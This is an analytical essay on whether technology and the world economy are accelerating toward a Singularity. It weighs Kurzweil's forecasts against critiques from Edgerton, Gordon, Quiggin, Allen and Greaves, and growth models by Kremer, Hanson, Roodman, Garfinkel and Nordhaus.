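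Edgerton's best example about speed comes from aviation. In the 1960s, pilots flew the X-15 rocket plane at 6.7 times the speed of sound. In March 2004, NASA's unmanned X-43A flew for ten seconds at about seven times the speed of sound, and a newspaper praised a century of steady advance since the Wright brothers. The bomber that carried the X-43A into the air dated from the 1950s and had also launched X-15s. A second X-43A got close to ten times the speed of sound that November, so the record rose by less than half in 37 years.

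Edgerton uses economic growth and productivity to judge the overall pace of change. According to a 2007 review in American Scientist, he admits these are crude substitutes but can't find better ones, and he reports a widespread slowdown in the later decades of the twentieth century.

Edgerton doesn't deny that technology changes quickly. In the strategy+business interview *Technology and Its Discontents*, he says he wants to celebrate rapid change and objects only to "pseudo-change" and the "cult of future change". He was harsher about AI in his December 2017 evidence to a House of Lords committee, recorded in UK Parliament's *AI oral evidence volume*. He said that the sociologist Harry Elmer Barnes had announced in 1948 that atomic energy and supersonic flight would bring a fourth industrial revolution, then decided in the 1960s that the fourth had begun in 1935 and a fifth was under way.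 Edgerton also read out a 1963 speech in which Harold Wilson, soon to be prime minister, said that computers already had far better memory and judgement than any human being. He concluded that, unless there was evidence to the contrary, people should assume that most such talk was "reheated nonsense from a hundred years ago".

That is a sensible starting assumption, for the same reason that Adams's failed date justifies some doubt about Kurzweil's. But Edgerton allowed for contrary evidence, and there is much more of it now than in 2017. Wilson was wrong about the computers of 1963, but unlike them, computers in 2026 can hold a conversation and write a program from a description in English.

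### Where progress slowed

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the American economist Robert Gordon attributes the slowdown to the kinds of inventions people made. He argues that between 1870 and 1970 Americans gained electric light, running water, cars, telephones, air travel and effective medicine, and that most of these changes could happen only once. When every house has piped water, no later improvement in plumbing can matter as much. Since 1970, he says, the main advances have been in entertainment, communications and computing, which make up a limited part of life.

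Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian scientist who writes about energy, reaches a similar conclusion from growth curves. In *Growth* (2019), he collects data on organisms, machines, cities and economies, and finds that various S-curves describe most of them. In his 2015 essay *Moore's Curse*, he complains that rapid progress in chips has given people false expectations about everything else. Crop yields, the efficiency of power stations and the energy needed to make steel have typically improved by about 2% a year. At that rate, doubling takes 35 years, whereas computing power per dollar doubled every 16 months between 2005 and 2023.

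The figures below for travel and turbines come from Smil, and those for life expectancy and productivity support Gordon's case. Total factor productivity is the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain. Economists use it as a rough measure of technical progress.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of intercontinental passenger travel | From 35 km/h in 1900 to 885 km/h in 1958 | Almost no change |
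| Output of the largest steam turbines | From 1 megawatt in 1899 to 1,000 in 1965 | About 1,750 by 2018 |
| US life expectancy at birth | From 47 years in 1900 to 68 in 1950 | 77 in 2000 |
| US total factor productivity | Up 1.9% a year, 1920 to 1970 | Up 0.6% a year to 1994, 1.0% to 2004 and 0.4% to 2014 |

The travel and turbine curves levelled off decades ago, so this objection doesn't depend on predicting when a rising curve will level off. Such predictions are often wrong, as Hubbert's was about oil. The two curves are also a problem for Kurzweil's claim that a new method takes over when an old one reaches its limits. Aviation had a new method in Concorde, which carried passengers at twice the speed of other airliners from 1976 to 2003, but airlines never adopted it widely because it burned so much fuel and cost so much. Edgerton calls it an economic failure. To replace an old method,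 a new one therefore has to be worth its price as well as physically possible.

Productivity is harder to interpret. Official statistics miss much of the benefit of free services such as online maps, although Gordon replies that they missed even more when people first got clean water and antibiotics. New technology can also take decades to affect productivity. The first power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories did not get most of the benefit until the 1920s, after their owners had rearranged them around electric motors.

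In a 2012 paper, Gordon also asks readers whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002, including Facebook and the iPad, or give up running water and indoor toilets. He expects them to keep the toilets. But this compares how much people need the two things, not how fast technology was improving when each was invented. Most people would also give up toilets before farming, even though technology was improving more slowly when farming began ten thousand years ago.

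### Kurzweil's answer that everything becomes information

Kurzweil accepts that progress is slow in many fields, but he expects it to accelerate as those fields become information technologies. Once researchers can represent genes, molecules or buildings as data, they can design and test them on computers, and progress then speeds up as computing gets cheaper. In 2024 he gave the example of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, which the company designed within two days of getting the virus's genetic sequence.

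The same example shows the difficulty. Moderna settled the design in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December, because the company had to test it on tens of thousands of people. If computers take over a fraction f of the work on a project and do it instantly, the whole project speeds up only by a factor of

1 / (1 − f).

If computers can speed up only the steps that take half of a project's time (f = 50%), the project still takes at least half as long as before, however fast the computers are. A tenfold speed-up requires f to be at least 90%, and a hundredfold one requires at least 99%. Kurzweil expects simulated trials to replace most human ones, which would raise f. For that to work, biologists would have to understand the body well enough for regulators to trust the simulations, and cheaper computing alone does not give them that understanding.

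Cheap computing can also keep old technologies going. Edward Tenner's review of Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old* in the London Review of Books describes the Rolamite, a new kind of bearing patented in 1967. It could have controlled machines through shapes cut into a metal band, but programmable chips soon controlled them more cheaply, so manufacturers never built its most ingenious versions. Tenner also points out that the slowdown may have happened because inventors had used up the easy discoveries, as Gordon believes, or because the world was in a lull between two bursts of invention. The travel and productivity figures fit either explanation.

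Life expectancy will provide an early test of Kurzweil's answer. He expects that by about 2030 the best-informed people will gain at least a year of remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen linearly for 160 years, by almost three months a year.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

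The Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book for the blog Crooked Timber in *Singularity draft review* (2005). He wrote that progress outside computing and communications had "slowed to a crawl". He could download shelves of books in minutes, but his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one by steamship. Americans, he said, spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier. He thought biotechnology had produced nothing in decades to compare with penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

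Quiggin still took the argument from Moore's law seriously, and asked what would happen to an economy in which one sector kept getting cheaper. He saw two possibilities. Computers might keep doing much the same things at almost no cost, in which case they would eventually stop contributing to growth. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, as it had with photography and music, until most of the economy improved as fast as computing. He estimated that the rate of technical progress in communications had jumped around 1990 from 4 or 5% a year to 70%.

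Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is e and the price is P, then

total spending on computing is proportional to P^(1−e).

Suppose the price of computing halves ten times, to about a thousandth of its starting level. If e is 1.2, spending quadruples, and computing takes a growing share of the economy. If e is 0.8, spending falls to a quarter. Spending stays the same only when e is exactly 1, so Quiggin calls steady growth a "knife-edge". In 2005 he thought e was a little above 1. He was unconvinced that the Singularity was near but would not rule out an enormous acceleration in growth. William Nordhaus, another economist, later devised formal tests of whether such an acceleration had begun.

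This argument is more useful than observing that cars improve slowly, because it explains how slowly improving sectors could either hold back the economy or shrink to an insignificant share of it. Its weakness is that the elasticity can change. Buyers may want far more computing at first and then have enough, or a new use such as AI may revive demand that seemed satisfied.

Quiggin has since republished the review several times. In *Singularity review repost* (2012), he saw little need to change it. On 19 October 2026 he posted it again as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). He wrote in the subtitle that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away, but gave no argument for that figure in the new introduction. He was more cautious on 29 November, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). He wrote that if superintelligent agents become a reality, AI will grow fast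 enough to take over the economy. Otherwise, he expected it to transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, and he expected investors to lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible but said nobody could be sure.

### Cost trends in 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and two colleagues tested whether cost trends like Kurzweil's are reliable enough for forecasting. They collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels and transistors. For each possible starting year, they fitted six different formulas to the data up to that year, used them to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

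One formula was a generalised Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. It is named after an engineer who studied aircraft production in 1936. Wright's law produced the most accurate forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as accurate.

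The two did almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If total output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% every two years, as Moore's law would also predict. Their predictions differ when production stops growing. If the factories kept making the same number of units each year, the next three doublings of total output would take about 3, 6 and 12 years, so the cost would fall more and more slowly.

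These results support Kurzweil's case to the extent that they show costs falling exponentially in many technologies, not only in computing. But the rates differ enormously between technologies, and under Wright's law the trend continues only while people keep buying much more of the product. This is another reason to doubt that his curve would continue through a collapse in investment.

Farmer and François Lafond worked out how uncertain such forecasts are in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it falls by a typical amount, plus or minus a random shock. If K is the size of a typical shock, m the number of years of past data and h the number of years ahead, the typical forecast error is

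K · √(h + h²/m).

The first term under the square root comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from estimating the slope with a limited number of past observations. The effect of even a small error in the slope grows with every year of the forecast.

Solar panels make a good example. Their cost fell by about 10% a year between 1980 and 2013, with shocks of about 15%. For a forecast from 2013 to 2030, h is 17 and m is 33, so the error is

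0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) ≈ 0.76.

Farmer and Lafond found that shocks also tend to carry over from one year to the next, which raises the error to about 1.03. The central forecast for 2030 is 18% of the 2013 cost. Because the error is in logarithms, one typical error either way multiplies or divides the forecast by 2.8, giving a range of 6.5% to 51%. The true cost should fall outside this range about one time in three. There was about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

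As with estimates of the brain's computing power, an error of this size shifts a predicted date less when the trend is fast. A factor of 2.8 shifts the date at which solar panels reach a given cost by about ten years. For computing, it shifts the date by only about two years, although shocks to computer prices have been larger. The method gives Kurzweil a fairly good forecast of how much computing a dollar will buy, provided the trend does not change for a reason without precedent in the data. Farmer and Lafond also left out technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, so their error ranges do not cover the risk of picking a technology that never improves.

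### Why cheaper computing does not forecast what computers will do

The price of a technology measures what goes into it, but its usefulness can grow at a very different rate. Quiggin gives the example of weather forecasting, where each equal improvement may require multiplying computing power by the same factor. If each extra day of accurate forecasts takes ten times as much computing, forecasts improve linearly while computing power grows exponentially. With computing power per dollar doubling every 16 months, the same budget would then buy one extra day about every four and a half years.

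People easily confuse growth in the computing used to train AI with growth in what AI can do. In a *Spectator* review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, Honigmann cites research by Epoch AI as suggesting that AI improves just over fourfold every year, and concludes that it could be more than a thousand times as powerful by 2029. Epoch's figure was for growth in the computing used to train the leading models. A model trained with a thousand times as much computing is usually much better, but there is no obvious sense in which it is a thousand times better at writing a contract or diagnosing an illness.

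### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves based their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near* on this gap between hardware and intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argue that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves did not expect any of these to succeed by 2045.

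They thought understanding would come too slowly because of what they called the "complexity brake". Their main example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), is that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find between neurons, so understanding its structure is "getting harder as we learn more". Deeper knowledge also requires more specialists and more complicated theories.

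Kurzweil's own model shows how much such a brake could slow progress. In it, knowledge of how to build computers, W, grows at a rate proportional to W. If each new discovery also became harder in proportion to W, the two effects would cancel out, and knowledge would grow by the same amount each year instead of exponentially. Economists have since found that research does get harder in several industries, though not necessarily at this rate.

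In his reply, which *Technology Review* published that October, Kurzweil argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than it looks. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes of information, which compress to about 50 million because so much of it repeats. He estimated that half of this describes the brain, which is less information than many commercial programs contain. The brain has trillions of connections, but it forms them by repeating a few patterns with random variation and then learning from experience. He concluded that scientists need to understand these patterns rather than each connection.

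The argument shows that a short description of how a brain develops probably exists, but not that scientists will soon understand it. A protein's sequence is a short string of letters, yet biologists spent half a century trying to predict from such strings how proteins fold. The genome also works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry supplies much of the information the genome leaves out.

Kurzweil had better answers about software. Allen and Greaves had described existing AI programs as narrow and brittle. In response, Kurzweil pointed to IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* earlier that year after acquiring most of its knowledge by processing about 200 million pages of text. He also cited a standard planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and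 better algorithms by a further factor of 43,000. This example shows that software doesn't always lag behind hardware, though a single problem can't establish a general rate of progress in software.

Developers eventually built capable language models from scratch. The complexity brake may be real in neuroscience, but Allen and Greaves were wrong to expect it to keep AI narrow too. Kurzweil was right that machines could learn by reading, although much of his reply defended reverse-engineering the brain, which developers turned out not to need.

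### How Kurzweil's predictions have turned out

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in detail. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2010 he judged 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 to be correct, an accuracy of 86%. He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a year or two. Without those 12, the score is 78%. By another count, 102 of 108 predictions were right, or 94%.

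Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to check the predictions independently. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that their verdicts on the predictions for 2009 were split roughly evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong was the most generous marker. The harshest group judged 30% of the predictions true and 57% false, and could not decide about the rest. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50% but was still an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the exercise as one of its five case studies.

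The predictions for 2019 did much worse. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 predictions, and more than half of the judgements were strongly negative.

The scoring rules explain some of the disagreement. Assessors could rate a prediction true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or say they could not decide. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* were to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true. A prediction of a major pandemic in 2018 would count as false or weakly false because of the date, but a prediction of one "around 2018" could count as true. Assessors also had to judge predictions against the world as it was in 2019, before Covid-19 pushed people into working and meeting online.

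Kurzweil counted near misses as correct, while the outside assessors held him to the year. They also had to decide how to score predictions that contained several claims. Armstrong was willing to call such a prediction weakly true if most of it was right, and he gave Kurzweil more than 50%. A reader who required every part to be right gave Kurzweil only 10 to 20%. This choice can change the score a lot even if assessors agree on all the facts. If each prediction makes three independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being right, an assessor who scores the claims separately will report 70%, and one who requires all three to be right will report 34%.

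These percentages don't measure skill, because nobody knows what an ordinary well-informed forecaster would have scored. Armstrong says that even 30% is far better than chance, since most of the predictions were not simple yes-or-no questions. That holds for bold predictions, but the rules give equal credit to near-certain ones, such as a prediction about breathing oxygen.

We can learn more from the kinds of mistake Kurzweil made than from the totals. He expected that by 2009 people would produce most text by dictating to a computer, and that by 2019 they would routinely use displays built into glasses and contact lenses. Dictation software existed in 2009, and companies were selling or developing such displays in 2019, but few people used them. Kurzweil predicted what engineers could build more accurately than what other people would want, which is the distinction Edgerton draws between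 invention and use.

Kurzweil believes that most long-range forecasts underestimate future technology because people expect progress to continue in a straight line. But many of his own failed predictions for 2019 were overestimates. His record was worse at twenty years than at ten, as one would expect if errors grow with the length of the forecast. In 2005 he published his forecast of a Singularity in 2045, forty years ahead.

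### The 2029 date in 2026

Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 may turn out much better. When he first made it in 1999, few experts agreed. He recalls that most attendees at a Stanford conference soon afterwards expected it to take about a hundred years. In 2026 some forecasters expect human-level AI before 2029 and others expect it around the middle of the century, so his date is now early but within the usual range of opinion.

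Whether Kurzweil is right will depend partly on the test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, people held five-minute text conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, and picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor sets a much more demanding test, since each of three judges must interview every candidate for two hours. His broader prediction, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", is harder still to meet, because it includes physical work and every specialist skill.

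If AI does reach that level around 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for a date he has stood by for thirty years. That would not confirm his prediction of a Singularity in 2045, which also requires the acceleration to continue after 2029 and spread to the rest of life.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in September 2026 that the Singularity was here but "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem, but he still unloaded the dishwasher. Quiggin thinks the Singularity has been postponed, but he describes much the same situation, with AI transforming mathematics and leaving other fields largely unaffected. Aaronson's test is whether the news of 2026 would have looked like the beginning of a Singularity to someone in 2006. Kurzweil's definition is stricter, because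 it requires technology to have transformed human life as a whole.

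## Whether economic history points to a singularity (1993 to 2021)

Kurzweil's price charts cover one industry, and his milestones have no unit of measurement. Economists who study very long periods avoid both problems by using world population and gross world product, the total value of what the world economy produces in a year. Both have grown far faster in the last two centuries than ever before. Economists disagree about whether this growth was the end of one long acceleration or a separate jump, and about whether cheap computing could accelerate growth again.

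### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied the economic theory that the doomsday equation lacked. He started from the fact that an idea such as a better plough takes the same effort to invent whether ten farmers copy it or ten million. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use every idea.

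The other half of the theory comes from Malthus. When better farming makes people richer, more of their children survive, and the population grows until income per head falls back to its old level. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested this by comparing countries between the years 1 and 1500. Better land and more advanced technology led to denser populations but not to noticeably higher income per head.

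Kremer's equations put the two halves together. Let p be population and A the level of technology, with a fixed amount of land. Output is

A · p^α,

where α is less than 1 because each extra farmer on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per head is therefore A · p^(α−1). If it always returns to the same level, p^(1−α) has to rise in proportion to A, which means that

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α).

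With α = 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology eventually feeds about 3% more people. Technology in turn improves in proportion to the number of possible inventors, so its growth rate is g · p, where g is each person's research productivity. Substituting this gives

growth rate of p = [g / (1 − α)] · p.

This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. Von Foerster and his students had assumed that larger populations grow faster, but Kremer derived it from two claims that historians can check separately.

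He then tested the result on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. On his best-fitting line, the annual population growth rate rises by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people, and a population near zero hardly grows. The growth rates in the table are averages from the year shown to the next date in his data. The last row extends his line to 2020.

| Year | Population (billions) | Actual growth per year | Growth on Kremer's line |
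|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 0.43 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 0.90 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1.63 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 1.81% | 2.33% |
| 2020 | 7.9 | 1.0% | 4.1% |

The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, but this figure depends heavily on the twentieth century, when both population and growth were much higher than before. The figure fell to 62% when Kremer gave more weight to longer periods. He argued that the trend is also visible earlier. By his estimates, growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600.

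His other test compares societies that were isolated from one another, so it doesn't depend on growth rates. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If more people have more ideas, the larger places should have advanced further by 1500, and they had. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and the Americas were ahead of Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If size made no difference, the chance of the five places ranking in exactly this order would be 1 in 120.

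Large landmasses have other advantages, though, such as more plants and animals to domesticate. The population densities also fit less well than the ranking. When Kremer adjusted his equation to match the Old World in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate he was using.

Kremer also considered whether technology could have accelerated its own growth without more people, which would be closer to Kurzweil's theory. This would reproduce the population record only if each doubling of technology made technology grow about eight times as fast. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, but its growth had not sped up by anything close to that. Kurzweil's model of computing needs much weaker feedback, but weaker feedback could not explain the long acceleration in population growth.

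### Why growth left the curve around 1960

In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0. The doublings took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, the last ending in 1995. The next also took about 20 years. Growth accelerated for most of the period and then stopped accelerating.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that the singularity had in effect been "cancelled" around 1960, because extra output no longer led to more people, as it had in Kremer's loop. For thousands of years, people had used extra output to raise more children, some of whom grew up to invent things. In the twentieth century, richer people began to have fewer children. They bought machines instead, such as tractors, which could do the work of twenty farmhands but could not invent new technology.

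Kremer had predicted that prosperity, not famine, would slow population growth. Women can have only so many children, so once technology improves fast enough, population can't keep up and income per head rises. At high incomes, parents choose smaller families. On Alexander's reading, this also explains the industrial revolution. Total output stayed on its old curve, but technology began to improve faster than population could grow, so people became richer as well as more numerous.

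Falling birth rates explain why population stopped following the curve, but they don't fully explain why technology did. In Kremer's simple equation, the rate of technological progress depends on the number of people. Population was 2.6 times as large in 2020 as in 1960, so technology should have been improving 2.6 times as fast, but American productivity growth slowed. The timing is also wrong, because a drop in births in 1970 could hardly have reduced the number of inventions before the 1990s. Each person must also have been contributing less to progress, perhaps because the easier discoveries had already been made. Kremer allowed for this in a more general version of his model, and Alexander mentions it too.

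### Hanson's three phases

The American economist Robin Hanson doubted that economic growth had ever followed a single curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides the last two million years into phases of steady exponential growth. Each began when people found a new way of making a living.

| Phase | Doubling time of world output | Became dominant | Speed-up over the phase before |
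|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144-fold |

The transitions in his preferred version can be sudden or gradual. Farming replaced foraging quickly because the two competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so the shift to industry was slower and was still under way when he wrote.

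Hanson then estimated that if the next phase brought a similar speed-up, world output would double every one to three weeks. At one doubling every two weeks, the economy would grow 67-million-fold in a year. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote of a doubling time "measured in days, not years", and in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, of a month or less. He admitted this sounds fantastic, but pointed out that a forecast of industrial growth would have sounded just as fantastic to a farmer.

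Hanson's dates for the next phase are much less certain than his estimates of its speed. If each phase lasts for a similar number of its own doublings, the next should begin in 2067, 2075 or 2120, depending on which earlier phase is the guide. If world output instead multiplies by a similar amount in each phase, the next should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Economic history contains only two transitions between phases. Hanson gets a third by including the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, but brain size does not measure economic output.

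His curve misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But it has eight adjustable numbers, several more than a hyperbola, and should fit better for that reason alone. A fairer test is to fit the curve to only part of the data. Given only the figures up to 1900, his preferred version predicts that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it grew 37-fold. More recently, the formula has overestimated growth. It gives about 5.5% a year for 2020, when the farming and industrial phases should have been contributing equally, but actual growth averaged 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

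### Roodman's model with random shocks

A plague or a lucky invention can make economic growth that follows a single smooth curve look like a series of separate phases. Roodman, working for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, added randomness to the hyperbolic equation to find out how much chance could explain. In his model, a shock changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth, so its effects can last for centuries.

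Roodman's data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts output at $1.6 billion (4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. The best fit has a B of about 0.55. When he ran the model many times from 10,000 BCE, some of the simulated histories exploded by 3000 BCE and others had still not done so by 5000 CE. When the model starts from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the chance that this never happens is one in 10⁶⁹.

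Forecasters shouldn't believe a probability like that, because it assumes that the equation is exactly right, and Roodman showed that it isn't. He refitted the model to the data before each date and compared the next actual figure with the model's simulations. If the model were right, the actual figures would be spread evenly across the range of simulated outcomes. Instead, growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the earlier trend predicted, and output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least nine out of ten simulations. Growth in recent decades has been slower than predicted, and all four figures since 1990 were low.

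Roodman's model has recently overestimated growth. On a hyperbola, the growth rate is 1 divided by the product of B and the years left until output becomes infinite. With B = 0.55 and that date set at 2047, growth should have been 6.5% in 2019 and should be almost 9% in 2026, but the world economy has been growing at about 3%. Roodman called his model the best statistical description of world economic history he had seen, but added that this meant little.

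He took the projected infinity seriously because ordinary economics leads to it. In the standard growth model, due to Robert Solow, technology improves at a constant rate whatever the economy does. Roodman's version lets people invest in technology as they invest in factories. Suppose an economy has 1 unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces 1 unit of output. In one generation it adds 1 unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can therefore add 4 units to each input, which triples them from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the generation after that, output rises 49-fold.

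The example shows that acceleration requires no unusual assumptions, only that a richer society invests more in technology and that this investment keeps raising output, but it doesn't show that the gains will continue. Roodman found that the model can still explode when ideas get somewhat harder to find, but that depends on how much harder they get, which his data on total output can't determine.

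### Garfinkel's doubts about the data

These models share much of their evidence. Hanson took most of his figures from the economic historian Brad DeLong, and DeLong (1998) had built them from Kremer's population estimates. Kremer's own figures after 10,000 BC come mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman's series also begins with the atlas's estimate of 4 million people. McEvedy and Jones wrote of their methods, "we haven’t just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six such datasets and describes the approach behind them all as "educated guess-work".

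In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found very little support for a hyperbolic trend before the industrial revolution. He thought a one-off change in the centuries around the revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

Whether population growth appears to have sped up can depend on one guess, the world population in the year 1. Kremer's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. By these figures, average growth rose from 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.061% afterwards. But modern estimates for the year 1 go as high as 400 million. If the true figure was 300 million, growth slowed from 0.043% to 0.023%.

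Christiano accepted in his comments that the early figures are too noisy to show much. He still preferred to explain the history as a continuous acceleration, because growth clearly sped up over several centuries after 1500, when the data are better, and because a theory of separate jumps needs more adjustable parameters. Garfinkel replied that even the later figures are guesses for most of the world, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas had given the Old World population a one-time boost. He added that a transition lasting three hundred years will look like a continuous acceleration in data from that period.

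Roodman made a more mathematical objection. Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy, which means an exponent B of 1. But any B above zero leads to infinity at a finite date, so evidence against B = 1 is not evidence against a singularity. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. He had also estimated B from population figures up to 1700, and got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, so the pre-industrial figures are consistent with both exponential and hyperbolic growth.

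Roodman's point is correct, but it gives little support for a Singularity this century, because the infinity would be centuries away if B were only just above zero.

Roodman and Garfinkel ended up close to agreement. Roodman thought growth may well have come in episodes, perhaps all of them now over. Garfinkel reasoned that if growth has jumped twice, the odds of at least one more jump are probably better than even. Another great acceleration is possible whether past growth came in jumps or followed a hyperbola, but Garfinkel's estimate includes no date. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also leaves it unclear whether forecasters should rely on the long acceleration or on the recent stagnation.

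### Whether computing can pull up the rest of the economy

Figures for total output don't show what matters most to Kurzweil, that one part of the economy improves much faster than the rest. William Nordhaus of Yale, who won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for his work on climate and growth, examined this imbalance in a 2015 draft. In the revised version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), he pointed out that people may love their iPhones but cannot eat the information they produce. Production also needs labour, energy and materials as well as information.

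Quiggin had asked how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper. Nordhaus added the question of how easily firms can use computing in place of other inputs to production. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 2% more computing per worker, the elasticity is 2.

A standard production formula shows what difference this makes. Let K be the amount of effective computing, L the amount of labour and σ the elasticity. Then

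output = [½ · K^r + ½ · L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ = 1, the formula becomes √(KL). The table shows output as computing grows and labour stays at 1.

| Computing | Output if σ = 0.8 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 32 | 96 |
| 1 million | 14.1 | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| 1 billion | 15.6 | 32,000 | 34 million |

With an elasticity of 0.8, output can never exceed 16, however much computing there is, because the shortage of labour limits it. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms can keep replacing labour with computing, and the economy eventually grows about as fast as computing does. The same chart of computer prices is compatible with either elasticity.

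Nordhaus's own example also lets people invest part of the output in more computers. He assumed an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers and technology that improves computing capital by 10% a year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages rise too, by 200% a year in year 80, although nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. In the long run the growth rate rises exponentially, which makes output a double exponential, like the curve in Kurzweil's 2001 essay.

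He then looked for signs of this in American data, mostly up to 2014, and defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 | – |
| Productivity growth speeding up | No | – |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes | About 2100 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No | – |
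| Information technology's share of capital rising | Yes | More than a century away |
| Hidden productivity gains in other industries | No | – |

Consumer spending did not point to a singularity either. Among 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of people's budgets. Spending on communications and information services did rise as their prices fell, which supports Quiggin's guess for that sector, but the sector was too small to change the overall result.

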